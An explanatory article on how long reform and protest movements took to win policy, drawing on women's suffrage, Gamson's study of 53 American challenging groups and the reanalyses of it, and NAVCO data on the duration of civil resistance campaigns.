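# How long historical reform and protest movements took from emergence to policy success

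## What counts as the start and the end of a reform campaign?

Reform and protest movements are sustained efforts by ordinary people to change how a society works, most often by changing its laws. Examples include the British campaign against slavery, the trade union campaign for shorter working days, the women's campaign for the vote, Black Americans' fight against segregation, and the temperance campaign that persuaded the United States to ban alcohol. All of them eventually obtained a major law. Subtracting the year a movement began from the year of its law is an unreliable way to measure how long it took, because few movements have a start date that historians agree on and some laws went unenforced for decades. Movements that never obtained a law also tend to be left out of the count.

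*The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010), a review of the sociological research, defines a political social movement as people and organizations who try to overcome a lack of power, and to change society through the state, by mobilizing regular citizens over a sustained period. The definition includes lobbying, lawsuits and press conferences as well as marches and civil disobedience. It excludes business and professional lobbies such as the American Medical Association, whose members already have a secure place in politics, and public opinion, which may sway lawmakers on its own. A movement may contain many movement organizations, some at odds with one another. The National Organization for Women is one example of a movement organization. Much of the difficulty in dating a movement is that, unlike an organization, it often has no founding date.

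Amenta and colleagues divide the making of a law into four stages. In agenda setting, lawmakers take up the issue. They then decide the content of the bill, which may give the movement's constituency much or little. Passage means winning enough votes, and implementation means putting the law into practice. In the studies they reviewed, protest was most influential at the agenda stage. A movement can therefore get its issue before a legislature early and wait a very long time for the later stages, so the date of its success depends on which stage is counted.

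### Four durations for women's suffrage

Four measures distinguish the possible start and end points. Condition-to-law time runs from the first appearance of the condition being protested to the main law against it. Organization-to-law time runs from the founding of the first lasting national organization to that law, and campaign-to-law time runs from the start of the final mass campaign to the law. Law-to-enforcement time runs from the main law to its effective enforcement. Even for the American movement for women's suffrage, the right to vote, which had one central demand and one main law, the four measures give very different lengths of time.

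| Measure | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition-to-law | 1776 (or earlier) | 1920 | 144 or more |
| Organization-to-law | 1869 | 1920 | 51 |
| Campaign-to-law | 1913 | 1920 | 7 |
| Law-to-enforcement (Black women in the South) | 1920 | 1965 | 45 |

Sources differ on when the Nineteenth Amendment, which bars the states and the federal government from denying the vote on account of sex, was ratified. Barber, in *Woman's Suffrage History Timeline*, gives August 26, 1920, while the National Archives' *19th Amendment at 100* (2020) gives August 18. According to the Library of Congress's *Historical Overview of the National Woman's Party*, Tennessee became the last of the thirty-six states needed on August 18, and the Secretary of State signed the amendment into law on August 26. Congress had passed it on June 4, 1919, so a historian who dates success by that vote ends the campaign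 fourteen months earlier.

The start is much harder to date. Popular accounts begin at Seneca Falls, the New York village where the first American women's rights convention met in July 1848, 72 years before the Nineteenth Amendment was ratified. In *Fight by Remembering* (Ms., 2019), the historian Lisa Tetrault argues that the movement had no single starting point. In her account, Elizabeth Cady Stanton and Susan B. Anthony began to present 1848 as the beginning only in the 1870s, when they needed a story that would strengthen their own leadership and focus a sprawling movement on the vote. Newspapers in 1920 repeated the story and reported that Anthony had called the convention to order, though she was not there and joined the cause in 1851.

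Other historians disagree. *A Historiographical Examination of the Seneca Falls Convention* describes a "traditionalist" school for which the convention's demands, and the hostile replies to them, were the movement's official start. Tetrault grants that the convention mattered in 1848 but denies that everything afterward resulted from it. The 72-year figure is therefore much safer as the time between two events than as the length of one continuous campaign.

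The founding of national organizations gives a clearer start date. In 1866 Stanton and Anthony formed the American Equal Rights Association, which sought the vote for everyone. They left in 1869 in a quarrel over the Fifteenth Amendment, which enfranchised Black men but no women. The split produced two national organizations that year, the National Woman Suffrage Association under Stanton and Anthony and the American Woman Suffrage Association under Lucy Stone and her allies. They merged in 1890, and the merged organization continued until the Nineteenth Amendment became law in 1920. Counting from 1869, the campaign took 51 years.

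The four stages of policy took up unequal shares of those 51 years. A member of Congress introduced the amendment in 1878, and Barber notes that its wording had not changed when it passed 41 years later. Its content was settled at the outset, so nearly all the delay was in passage. The issue also did not stay on the agenda. The Library of Congress's *Brief Timeline of the National Woman's Party* records that the Senate defeated the amendment in March 1914, in its first vote on the matter since 1887.

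That long stall is the best argument for dating the start of the final campaign to 1913. Alice Paul and Lucy Burns, two Americans who had worked with the militant wing of the British suffrage movement, took over the national association's neglected congressional committee in December 1912. They brought more than 8,000 marchers to Washington on March 3, 1913, the day before Woodrow Wilson's inauguration, and in April they founded the Congressional Union, which became the National Woman's Party. Its members picketed the White House from January 1917, and some were imprisoned and went on hunger strike. Wilson endorsed the amendment on January 9, 1918, and the House passed it the next day. Ratification came seven years and four months after the Congressional Union was founded.

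Paul's seven years may not show how long a determined campaign needs, because hers benefited from earlier state victories and the First World War. Wyoming had entered the Union with woman suffrage in 1890, Colorado had adopted it in 1893, and other western states had followed. The Congressional Union urged women in these states to vote as a bloc in the elections of 1914 and 1916. After the United States entered the war in 1917, officials found it harder to refuse the vote to women whose labor they needed. The start could also be dated to 1916, when Carrie Chapman Catt, president of the larger and more moderate national association, presented her own plan for victory. Counting from then would cut the campaign to four years.

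Condition-to-law time fits women's suffrage badly, since women's exclusion from the vote is older than the United States. Barber's chronology opens in 1776, when Abigail Adams asked her husband John, then at the Continental Congress, to "Remember the Ladies." Counting from 1868, when the Fourteenth Amendment first put the word "male" in the Constitution, gives 52 years. The measure works better for grievances with a datable start, such as the hazards of factory work.

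Many women still could not vote after the Nineteenth Amendment. Sharon Harley's *African American Women and the Nineteenth Amendment*, published by the National Park Service, describes how Black women in the South faced the same legal devices and violence that had already driven Black men from the polls. Poll taxes and literacy tests did not mention sex, so the amendment did not remove them. Some Black women in the South registered in 1920, but registrars turned most away. When they asked the leading suffrage organizations for help, Tetrault writes, white women refused them. Catt's national association disbanded once the amendment was law, so a large part of its constituency lost its organization 45 years before it could use the right.

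The Voting Rights Act of 1965, which sent federal examiners to register voters, is the usual end point for those 45 years. The Economic Policy Institute's *Black voter registration in selected southern states* gives registration rates for March 1965, before the act, and September 1967, after it. The share of Black adults registered rose from 6.7 to 59.8 percent in Mississippi and from 19.3 to 51.6 percent in Alabama, but only from 69.5 to 71.7 percent in Tennessee, so 1965 is a much better end point for the Deep South than for the region as a whole. These figures combine men and women, so they are only a proxy for women's registration. The Justice Department's *Introduction To Federal Voting Rights Laws* reports that by 1988 the gap between white and Black registration in Mississippi had shrunk from 63 percentage points to 6.

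Enforcement is as hard to date precisely as the other markers. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Political Participation* (1968) found a "great upsurge" in Black registration and voting, but also new obstacles: measures that diluted Black votes, rules that kept Black candidates off the ballot, and intimidation by people poor voters depended on for a living. By a strict standard of enforcement, the campaign was still unfinished in 1968.

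### Victory, partial victory and reversal

Amenta and colleagues point out that asking whether a group mainly achieved its goals is a good test of success when a movement has one important political aim, such as votes for women or the banning of alcohol. William Gamson, the sociologist who made this test standard, paired it with a second kind of success, the acceptance of a group by its opponents. But most movements have several goals or vague ones. The textbook chapter *The Outcomes of Social Movements* cites "the liberation of women" and "saving the environment" as goals whose achievement no one could date, and notes that factions within a movement often want different things.

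A movement can also win gains for its supporters without getting its program enacted. The Townsend movement, which started in 1934, demanded $200 a month for every American aged sixty or over, paid for by a sales tax. Congress never enacted the plan, but it passed the Social Security Act in 1935. *Intricacies of Social Movement Outcome Research and Beyond* (Suh 2012) follows Amenta in treating the act as partly a response to the movement. The movement never succeeded if success means enacting its program, but it took about a year if success means benefits for older Americans. Amenta and colleagues prefer to look at collective benefits, meaning gains that reach a whole group, including members who took no part in winning them. This standard includes cases like Townsend's, but such a benefit may have come about without the movement, so researchers have to establish that the movement helped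 cause it before using its date to measure how long success took.

Some victories do not last. The sociologists Bert Useem and Jack Goldstone separate victory, the defeat of the immediate target, from lasting success, which depends on a shift among the wider set of groups with a stake in the issue. The Fifteenth Amendment, which became part of the Constitution on March 30, 1870, shows the difference. The Commission on Civil Rights recounts that the military governments of the defeated South had by then registered more than 700,000 Black voters, slightly more than the number of white ones, and that southern states sent fourteen Black members to the House of Representatives in this period. White supremacists regained control by violence and fraud, in Mississippi by 1875. In 1890 Mississippi began to require anyone who wished to register to give a "reasonable" interpretation of its constitution,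 a test that registrars could use to fail Black applicants at will. Lasting success arguably came 95 years after the amendment, with the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

A movement can also weaken after it wins. Suh reports that the American women's movement shrank after 1920 and spent the years from 1945 to 1960 in what the sociologist Verta Taylor called the doldrums, when networks of activists kept it alive until its revival in the 1960s. Women, or at least white women, kept the vote throughout, but a later scholar could reasonably count either one movement with a long pause or two separate movements, and the two counts would give quite different durations.

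### Dating the same movement twice

Harvey Waterman's *Reasons and Reason* (1981), published in *World Politics*, compares 58 cases of collective political action from several centuries. It treats the American women's rights movement as separate from the suffrage movement. It dates the women's rights movement from 1961 and leaves the suffragists out. It dates the civil rights movement from about 1945, about 19 years before the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Counting from the founding of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People in 1909 gives 55 years, and counting from the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955 gives nine.

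He dates temperance from 1870 to 1933, ending with the repeal of national Prohibition rather than with its start in 1920. This suits his aim of explaining when and why people act together, since people defending a law are still acting together. But his 63 years can't be used to measure how long temperance campaigners took to win. Published start and end dates nearly always depend on the author's purpose, so a table of durations assembled from different authors will mix dates chosen for different purposes.

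Waterman also explained that he had compiled his list by working backward from events, which gave him many well-researched cases in which collective action had occurred. Gamson had followed groups forward from their beginnings, which had the advantage that their outcomes varied. For measuring how long reform takes, this difference matters more than the choice between 1848 and 1869.

### Counting the movements that did not win

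Survivorship bias is the error of judging typical durations only from movements that won and are remembered. The literature is prone to it because, as Amenta and colleagues observe, research on political influence consists mainly of case studies of the largest movements. A related problem is censoring, which means that the final duration is unknown for movements that had not won when observation stopped. Three years after its victory, for example, the National Woman's Party proposed another amendment, guaranteeing equal rights regardless of sex, which is still not part of the Constitution. That campaign has lasted more than a century, and leaving it out of an average would make American women's campaigns look quicker than they were.

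Ten invented movements make the size of the effect visible. Suppose that an observer follows each of them for 60 years from its founding.

| Movement | Years from founding to its law |
|---|---|
| A | 8 |
| B | 12 |
| C | 20 |
| D | 30 |
| E | 40 |
| F | 50 |
| G, H, I, J | No law after 60 years |

A historian who counts only the winners has six cases, with a median duration (the middle value in order of length) of 25 years, halfway between 20 and 30. Including all ten movements raises the median to 45 years, between E and F. It doesn't depend on when, or whether, G, H, I and J win, because all four rank behind F. If a fifth movement had also failed to win, the median would have fallen between a known duration and an unknown one, and an observer could have said only that it was longer than some figure.

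The hazard rate is the chance that a movement which has not yet won will win in the next year. Dividing the number of wins by the total years that movements spent waiting gives a rough estimate. The six winners waited 160 years between them (8 + 12 + 20 + 30 + 40 + 50) and the other four waited 240, so the estimate is six wins in 400 years, or 1.5 percent a year. Counting only the winners gives six wins in 160 years, or 3.75 percent. If the rate stays constant, a movement has about a 14 percent chance of winning within ten years based on all ten movements, and about 32 percent based on the winners alone. A campaigner who reads only histories of successful movements will therefore overestimate that chance by a factor of more than two.

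If G and H had disbanded after 20 years, they would have spent a combined 40 years waiting instead of 120, and the hazard rate for movements still active would rise to six wins in 320 years, or 1.9 percent a year. The median for all ten would stay at 45 years, because a movement that disbands still has not won. The hazard rate is the right figure for a movement that is sure to persist, while the median is right for one that has only just begun.

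Real movements also start in different years, so observers follow some for much less time than others. If J had begun only 25 years before the observer stopped, dropping it would discard 25 years of evidence that winning is slow, while counting it as a permanent failure would assume that it never wins. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, counts J among the movements still without a law until year 25 and then removes it. When D wins in year 30, it is one of six still under observation instead of one of seven, and the estimated share still without a law falls from 70 percent to 58. After E's win in year 40 the share falls to 47 percent, so the estimated median is 40 years.

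A single hazard rate assumes that the chance of success is the same every year, which was not true of women's suffrage. One law in the 51 years after 1869 gives an average of about 2 percent a year. But the Senate did not vote on the amendment between 1887 and 1914, so its chance of passing in any of those years was close to zero. In 1919 the amendment, with the same wording, passed both houses within about two weeks.

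## How many of 53 American protest groups won, and when?

Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975, second edition 1990) followed 53 American groups from their beginnings, and 26 of them won most or all of what they sought for the people they represented. How long the winners took is harder to establish because Gamson measured whether groups won, not how fast. The main evidence on timing comes from Jack Goldstone, who reanalyzed Gamson's data in 1980 and concluded that a group's organization and tactics had no bearing on when it succeeded.

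### Which groups Gamson chose

Gamson was testing pluralism, a view associated with the political scientist Robert Dahl that the American political system was open enough for any group with a serious grievance to organize, bargain and get a hearing. Gamson doubted this, so he looked at groups that had started outside the political system. To count as a "challenging group", a group had to be mobilizing people whom nobody had yet mobilized, and its opponent had to be outside that constituency. This excluded self-help societies that wanted only to reform their own members.

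William Gamson compiled a list of several hundred groups from the writings of historians and drew from it at random, keeping those that had been active between 1800 and 1945. Of the resulting 53 groups, 20 were occupational (mostly trade unions), 17 were reform groups, ten were socialist and six were right-wing or nativist (hostile to immigrants). They ranged from the League of American Wheelmen, a cyclists' association that campaigned for better roads, to the German American Bund, which supported the Nazis.

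Gamson drew his groups at random, which kept him from picking only famous winners but didn't remove all survivorship bias. He drew them from a list built from history books, and historians were unlikely to notice a society that met in one town for eighteen months and then dissolved. If such groups usually failed, the true success rate among all challengers was lower than Gamson's.

Critics also objected to the large share of trade unions in Gamson's sample. A union's opponent is usually an employer, and the union can win by signing a contract without any new law. Gamson's success rate therefore mixes union contracts with reforms enacted by Congress or the states, so it is not the share of campaigns that won the laws they sought.

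Gamson's rules for dating a challenge suited his purpose better than they suit measuring durations. A challenge could begin only once a group was trying to mobilize its constituency. It ended when the group dissolved, when it had been inactive for five years, or when its main opponents accepted it as a legitimate spokesman. Benefits counted as gains if they arrived during the challenge or within 15 years of its end. A group that dissolved in 1840, 20 years before its constituency got the law it wanted, would therefore count as a failure, although a historian of the wider movement would probably call it a pioneer.

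These rules also mean that the length of a challenge is not the same as the wait for success. If opponents accepted a group, the challenge ended at acceptance, but if the group collapsed, it ended at the collapse, and that length is little guide to how long victory would have taken.

A rough yearly rate of winning can be calculated from the number of wins and the average length of a challenge. If the 53 challenges lasted ten years on average, the groups spent 530 years trying in total, and 26 wins come to about 4.9 percent a year. At that rate, a group that never gave up would have an even chance of winning within 14 years. If the average challenge lasted 20 years, the rate would be half as high, and an even chance would take 28 years. The success rate is 49 percent in both cases, so it doesn't show how quickly groups won.

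### Two kinds of success, four outcomes

Gamson judged whether opponents had accepted a group by signs such as consultation, negotiation, formal recognition, or the inclusion of the group's people in the opponent's organization. His other test of success, new advantages, was whether the constituency received benefits the group had sought for it. Combining the two tests gives four possible outcomes.

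| | Won new advantages | Won no new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted by opponents** | Full response: 20 groups | Co-optation: 5 groups |
| **Not accepted** | Preemption: 6 groups | Collapse: 22 groups |

In preemption, the authorities grant benefits without accepting the group itself. The Townsend movement is an example if the Social Security Act counts as a new advantage for its members. In co-optation, the authorities give the group's leaders a role, but its constituency gets nothing.

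Fuller, in a summary of research on what makes movements effective, gives the success rate as 49 percent, which matches the 26 groups that won new advantages. Twenty-five groups, or 47 percent, won acceptance. Groups that won one usually won the other. Gamson found 20 such full responses, when about 12 would be expected if acceptance and new advantages were unrelated. According to *The Outcomes of Social Movements*, he made little use of the four outcomes after defining them and analyzed acceptance and new advantages separately for most of the book. The two mixed categories, with five and six groups, were too small for much separate analysis.

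The 49 percent comes from a sample of only 53 groups, so by the usual formula the rate for all the groups on his list could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 62 percent. That range assumes that the cases are independent. The sociologist Morris Zelditch pointed out in a 1978 review that they may not be, since one group's success could depend on the fate of another group in the sample. When one union wins recognition, for example, its neighbors may find recognition easier to get. If groups tend to succeed or fail together, the uncertainty is greater than that range.

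Gamson also counted groups, and one movement can contain several. The suffrage movement had two national organizations from 1869. If one had collapsed and the other had won, Gamson would have counted one failure and one success for a movement that got the vote. So a movement should be more likely to win than any one of its organizations, and it could take much longer to win than any single group lasts.

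Acceptance may also mean less today than it did in Gamson's period. Goldstone (2004), in *More social movements or fewer?*, argued that social movements usually involve people who are already active in politics and use protest as one tactic among several. He considered efforts to empower people shut out of politics, such as the women's rights movement, atypical. A group whose leaders also lobby and run candidates gains little from being treated as a legitimate participant, because it already had that status.

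### What the winners had in common

Gamson then compared winners and losers on their demands, organization and tactics. Groups with a single issue did better than groups with several. Successful groups also more often offered selective incentives, which are benefits reserved for those who take part, such as strike pay or insurance. These incentives address a collective action problem. If a strike raises wages for everyone in a trade, including those who didn't join it, each worker is tempted to let others do the striking.

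In Gamson's tables, the winners also tended to be more bureaucratic, by which he meant things like having a written constitution and a formal list of members. They tended to have one center of power and to avoid splitting into factions.

Gamson's most disputed finding concerned violence. Six of the eight groups that used it won new advantages, compared with 20 of the 38 that neither used nor suffered violence. None of the seven that suffered violence without using it won any. The groups that used violence included the Night Riders, tobacco farmers in Kentucky and Tennessee who attacked the property of buyers and of neighbors who sold to the tobacco trust. Gamson thought groups turned to violence when they were growing in confidence, so he saw it as partly a symptom of a challenge that was already going well and did not conclude that it caused success.

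This comparison includes only eight violent groups. If a historian judged two of the six winners differently, the success rate for violent groups would fall from 75 percent to 50, slightly below the rate for groups that stayed out of violence. *Was It Worth the Effort?* (Giugni 1998) describes conflicting results from studies of strikes as well. Snyder and Kelly found that violent strikes in Italy between 1878 and 1903 succeeded less often than peaceful ones, while Shorter and Tilly found that violence was associated with success in French strikes.

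There are doubts about the other findings too. *The pitfalls of winning* (Faupel, 2010) compared two early feminist organizations and found that single-issue organizations react faster and more sharply to changes around them but have trouble sustaining mobilization over the long term. This could explain how the single-issue advantage fits with the history of Catt's national suffrage association, which disbanded as soon as it had its amendment. A narrow demand may well help a group win but then leave it with no reason to stay together for the decades of enforcement.

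Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued in the 1970s that poor people's movements succeed to the extent that they avoid building strong organizations. Gamson's evidence points the other way, but his tables can't show whether organization or success came first. A union that wins recognition can collect dues and hire staff, which makes it look more bureaucratic to a historian. Losing may likewise cause factions, since people in a losing campaign have more to quarrel about.

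### Goldstone brings in the calendar

Several critics complained that Gamson's design was static and took too little account of time. He did devote a chapter to historical context, where he found that it mattered little whether a group acted in quiet or turbulent years, but that political crises did seem to affect outcomes. He focused mainly on what groups themselves controlled, while Goldstone thought historical context deserved more emphasis than the groups' own choices.

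Goldstone's 1980 reanalysis, *The Weakness of Organization*, began by questioning Gamson's data. He objected to some of the cases, including the many unions, and to how Gamson decided whether two organizations were distinct enough to count separately. He also objected to the treatment of outcomes, because a group's contemporaries may have thought it successful when it had gained little, and its constituency may have benefited for reasons unrelated to the group. He proposed enough changes to the sample that later researchers analyzed his version separately from Gamson's.

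After making these changes, Goldstone found that organization and tactics had no effect on whether groups succeeded. He then studied when they succeeded, using a stochastic model, which treats the timing of an event as random and is used to estimate how likely the event is in each period. If good organization speeds up victory, well-organized groups should win after fewer years than badly organized ones; otherwise, the waiting times of the two should differ only by chance. Goldstone found that the timing of success was independent of the challengers' organization and tactics.

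An invented example shows how Gamson's tables and Goldstone's result could both be right. Suppose that every group, whatever its structure, has a 3 percent chance of winning in any year it is still active, and that bureaucratic groups last 30 years while loose ones last ten. About 60 percent of the bureaucratic groups will win, against 26 percent of the loose ones. A table of outcomes would show a large advantage for bureaucracy, even though bureaucracy only kept groups active longer and did not raise their chance of winning in any given year. Research on strikes in late nineteenth-century Massachusetts fits this pattern, because union-backed strikes lasted longer and succeeded more often.

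If organization helps groups persist but doesn't help them win sooner, a movement can improve its odds by surviving but can do little to shorten the wait. How well a new campaign is run would then be little help in forecasting how long it will need.

Goldstone's evidence that organization had no effect is weaker than it sounds because so few groups won. If Gamson's own count of 26 winners were split into 13 well-organized and 13 loosely organized groups, luck alone could make one set's average wait about twice the other's, even if both kinds had the same chance of winning each year. A sample this size could detect organization making victory four times as fast, but it would quite often miss a doubling, which would still make a big difference to the people waiting.

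Goldstone argued that the groups' successes clustered in periods of broad national crisis. He thought a model based on such crises should replace resource mobilization, the theory that a movement's success depends mainly on the money, members and organization it can assemble.

The steel industry is an example. Steelworkers lost a violent strike at Homestead, Pennsylvania, in 1892 and a national one in 1919. In June 1936, during the Depression, union leaders founded the Steel Workers Organizing Committee, and U.S. Steel, the industry's largest company, signed an agreement with it in March 1937. The smaller steelmakers held out until 1941 and 1942, as the country prepared for and then entered World War II. The wait at U.S. Steel was nine months counted from the committee's founding, or 45 years counted from Homestead. The committee was active and better funded than its predecessors, but it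 also had the protection of a 1935 federal law on the right to organize, which no union had in 1892.

If crises set the timing, a group's wait depends heavily on the year it starts, so an average wait can misrepresent groups founded at different times. Suppose the chance of winning is 1 percent in an ordinary year and 15 percent in a crisis year, and each crisis lasts four years. A group founded at the start of a crisis has a 48 percent chance of winning before the crisis ends. A group founded just after a crisis, with 21 ordinary years ahead, has only a 19 percent chance of winning in those years.

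The crisis argument has weaknesses. A researcher who already knows when reforms passed may see crises in those years and overlook comparable turmoil in years when nothing passed. There were also few national crises between 1800 and 1945, so any finding about them rests on a handful of episodes, however many groups are in the sample. Crises may also lead people to found more groups, which would cluster some victories even if each group's chances stayed the same.

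### Gamson's reply and the other reanalyses

Gamson answered Goldstone in the same journal that year, in *Understanding the Careers of Challenging Groups*. Homer Steedly and John Foley, who had published their own reanalysis, joined in, and Goldstone replied. According to *The Outcomes of Social Movements*, the argument was mostly about method, and partly between defenders of resource mobilization and political process theorists, who think openings in the political system matter more than what a group does. Gamson later wrote that the exchange had gone beyond his book and revealed different approaches to sociological theory and method in general.

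Gamson's and Goldstone's positions are less opposed than their debate suggests. Gamson himself reported that crises had an effect, and nobody in the debate thought a group could win in a crisis after it had ceased to exist. A defender of Gamson can accept Goldstone's finding about timing and still hold that organization determines which groups survive until a crisis. Goldstone's result doesn't establish that claim, which needs separate evidence on how long groups of each kind survived.

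The other reanalyses mainly examined what set winners apart. Steedly and Foley (1979), in *The success of protest groups*, improved on Gamson's simple tables by using methods that weigh several factors at once. If groups with sweeping aims were also prone to factions, for example, a table of factions alone would make factions look responsible for failures that the aims had caused. They found that success was associated with, in order of importance, not trying to displace opponents, having many allies, avoiding factions, having specific and limited goals, and being willing to use sanctions.

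Displacement means trying to remove or destroy the opponent instead of changing its behavior. Gamson had found the same thing: of the 16 groups in his sample with such aims, one won new advantages, while 25 of the other 37 did. The difference is partly inherent in the groups' aims, because an employer can grant a union a raise and carry on, but no opponent can make a comparable concession to a group that wants it gone. Still, Gamson's overall success rate of 49 percent combines two very different rates, 6 percent for groups that sought displacement and 68 percent for the rest. The higher rate is the relevant one for groups that sought reform within the system.

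The reanalyses offer less support for Gamson's finding on violence than Giugni suggests. He counts Steedly and Foley's study among those that support it, and they did list willingness to use sanctions last among the factors related to success. But they write in their abstract that the use of violence "does not greatly aid the prediction" of success. Both statements may be true, since sanctions can include strikes and boycotts, but together they offer little support for the idea that violence wins.

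Steedly and Foley also reported that their models explained most of the variation in success among the 53 groups. With so few cases, a model that uses many characteristics can fit chance features of the sample as well as general patterns. A better test would be to predict the outcomes of groups outside the 53.

John Mirowsky and Catherine Ross (1981) asked whether success depended mainly on the protesters, on third parties who helped or repressed them, or on the wider situation. They used path analysis, which estimates how far one factor works through another. Factors under the protesters' control mattered most, above all their beliefs and goals, but also their organization. This supports Gamson against Goldstone, although beliefs and goals are not easily changed, since a revolutionary party that improved its odds by giving up revolution would become a different group.

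Scott Frey, Thomas Dietz and Linda Kalof (1992) came closest to settling the dispute over coding by running the analysis on three versions of the sample: Gamson's original, one with Goldstone's changes, and one with their own. Not trying to displace the opponent and having no factions stood out as helping groups win new advantages. They took this as support for Gamson's emphasis on what happens inside a group, but they also called for a model combining strategy with the structural constraints Goldstone had stressed.

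The two findings on displacement and factions are the most likely to hold up, though losing may itself produce factions. The advantages of bureaucracy, central control and violence are much less secure. Goldstone's result on timing has had less scrutiny, because the later reanalyses examined whether groups won, and a factor can strongly affect whether a group wins without affecting how soon. Gamson's own results support Goldstone's conclusion about crises, though that conclusion is based on one country and a small number of upheavals.

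In the early 1980s, a research group of the European Consortium for Political Research built on Gamson's work and tried to overcome these limits. It compared protest outcomes across countries and followed how groups and their opponents interacted over time, instead of recording one result per group at the end.

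## How long do civil resistance campaigns last?

In the main data set on mass campaigns against a government or an occupying power, Nonviolent and Violent Campaigns and Outcomes (NAVCO), nonviolent campaigns last about three years on average and violent ones about nine. These averages are often quoted, but NAVCO starts its count when large crowds appear, so they usually cover only the last part of a struggle.

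The political scientist Erica Chenoweth began the project with Maria Stephan in 2006. In a 2019 Harvard Gazette interview, *Nonviolent resistance proves potent weapon*, Chenoweth recalled believing at the time that only violent force had achieved major political change. But *The Success of Nonviolent Resistance Campaigns*, the opening chapter of their book *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), reports that nonviolent campaigns were nearly twice as likely as violent ones to succeed fully or partly.

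### What NAVCO counts

NAVCO covers maximalist campaigns, meaning mass campaigns to remove a government, end an occupation or secede. There are several versions.

| Version | Coverage | Period | One record for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 323 campaigns | 1900–2006 | Campaign |
| 2.0 | 250 campaigns | 1945–2006 | Year of each campaign |
| 2.1 | 389 campaigns | 1945–2013 | Year of each campaign |
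| 3.0 | Events in 26 countries | 1990–2011 | Event |

According to *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, 106 of the campaigns in version 1.1 of the NAVCO dataset were primarily nonviolent. In *Updating nonviolent campaigns*, Chenoweth and Shay (2022) made version 2.1 by correcting errors in version 2.0 and adding cases, including the Arab uprisings. They found that nonviolent campaigns have succeeded less often since 2001. Version 1.3, a later release in the first series, also draws on news reports.

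Chenoweth and Stephan define a campaign as a series of connected, visible actions aimed at a political goal. Unlike a spontaneous riot, it usually has recognizable leaders and often a name. Version 2.0 has more exact rules, which Williamson (2018) explains in *A long walk to freedom?* A campaign begins when coordinated protests or other collective actions with at least 1,000 participants occur within a year of each other. It ends when it achieves its goal or when its largest events draw fewer than 1,000 people.

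In the book, Chenoweth and Stephan count a campaign as a full success only if it achieved its stated goal within a year of its peak and helped bring about that result. They do not count the Greek resistance to Nazi occupation as one, because the Germans left mainly as a result of the Allied victory.

NAVCO's one-year limit is stricter than Gamson's rule, which allowed gains to arrive up to 15 years after a challenge ended. Myanmar's rulers crushed the Saffron Revolution in 2007, so it failed under NAVCO's rule. But Chenoweth told the Harvard Gazette that it ultimately led to the democratic reforms the government had made by 2012. Those reforms could count under Gamson's rule, although the army ended them with a coup in 2021.

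### Checking the averages of three and nine years

A rough check using Williamson's figures is consistent with the quoted averages of three years for nonviolent campaigns and nine for violent ones. Version 2.0 contains 1,726 campaign-years (one for each calendar year in which a campaign was active) for 250 campaigns, or 6.9 years per campaign. His analysis of nonviolent campaigns uses 258 of these campaign-years. If version 2.0 has no more than the 106 nonviolent campaigns in version 1.1, which covers a longer period, then nonviolent campaigns lasted at least 2.4 years on average, and the remaining 1,468 campaign-years are spread over at least 144 violent campaigns, which lasted at most 10.2 years on average.

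Measuring in campaign-years makes short campaigns look longer. The main protests against President Alberto Fujimori of Peru ran from July to November 2000, but they count as a full campaign-year. The data also cut off campaigns still under way in 2006, so some long insurgencies look shorter than they were.

Campaigns can also last much longer than the average, and the longest in version 2.0 lasted 59 years. Stockholm University's *Nonviolent movements not only win — they win faster* gives a better idea of the typical wait, based on a study led by Ilker Kalin of 381 campaigns between 1945 and 2013. The last column below is calculated from the study's figures.

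| | Won within one year | Won within three years | Yearly chance of winning in years two and three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent | 30% | 51% | About 16% |
| Violent | 9% | 13% | About 2% |

The study's 51 percent seems too high to be the share of all nonviolent campaigns that succeeded within three years. Chenoweth wrote in the Diplomatic Courier in 2016 that about 50 percent of them had succeeded between 1900 and 2015, and some of those took far longer than three years. The 51 percent may instead come from a method like the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which removes a campaign from the count when it collapses. If so, it is the chance that a campaign succeeds within three years if it keeps going, and the median time to success for such a campaign is just under three years. A campaign that has just begun has a lower chance because it may collapse.

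Successful nonviolent campaigns usually win quickly. Williamson notes that none of the protests that overthrew governments in Serbia, Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan between 2000 and 2005 lasted more than a few months. Every successful nonviolent campaign of the Arab Spring took less than a year. Only four nonviolent campaigns in his data took more than ten years to win. Violent campaigns can take much longer to win. The rebels of FROLINAT, the National Liberation Front of Chad, fought for 24 years before taking power in 1990, and the Free Aceh Movement in Indonesia fought from 1976 until it won autonomy in 2005.

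### Do nonviolent campaigns lose their chance as they age?

In his master's thesis at McGill University, Mark Williamson asked whether nonviolent campaigns become less likely to win as time passes. He expected them to, for two reasons. Each year without victory discourages protesters, whom a nonviolent movement cannot pay or force to stay. It also shows soldiers that their comrades are still obeying orders, so fewer dare to change sides.

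He treated each year of each campaign in version 2.0 as a separate observation and asked whether the campaign won that year. He used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a yes-or-no outcome depend on several factors. The model allowed the advantage of nonviolence to grow or shrink as a campaign aged, and it accounted for repression, foreign support, and the campaign's size and goal.

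A nonviolent campaign had about a 25 percent chance of winning in its first year and about a 10 percent chance in its tenth. The chance for a violent campaign was lower but fell by less than one percentage point over the same period. Nonviolent campaigns had a statistically significant advantage only until about the seventh or eighth year. The model's central estimate is that the advantage disappears after 13 years, but this is very uncertain because few nonviolent campaigns last that long.

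Williamson's yearly chances of success fit Kalin's figures for nonviolent campaigns. If the chance falls evenly from 25 to 10 percent, about 55 percent of campaigns that keep going will win within three years, close to Kalin's 51 percent. The fit is weaker for violent campaigns, whose yearly chance drops from 9 percent in the first year to about 2 percent afterward in Kalin's figures but stays nearly flat in Williamson's estimate.

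Campaigners may choose nonviolence when the government is already close to falling, which would make nonviolence look faster than it is. Williamson tried to correct for this by using a country's fertility rate as an instrumental variable, something that affects the choice of method but should affect success only through that choice. Fertility is a rough measure of gender equality, and earlier research had linked greater equality to nonviolent campaigns. With this correction, nonviolent campaigns had about a one-in-three chance of success in their first year, and that chance fell by about 2.5 percentage points a year. But the decline relative to violent campaigns was no longer statistically significant. Fertility may also be related to a government's strength in ways that his controls for wealth, democracy and population miss.

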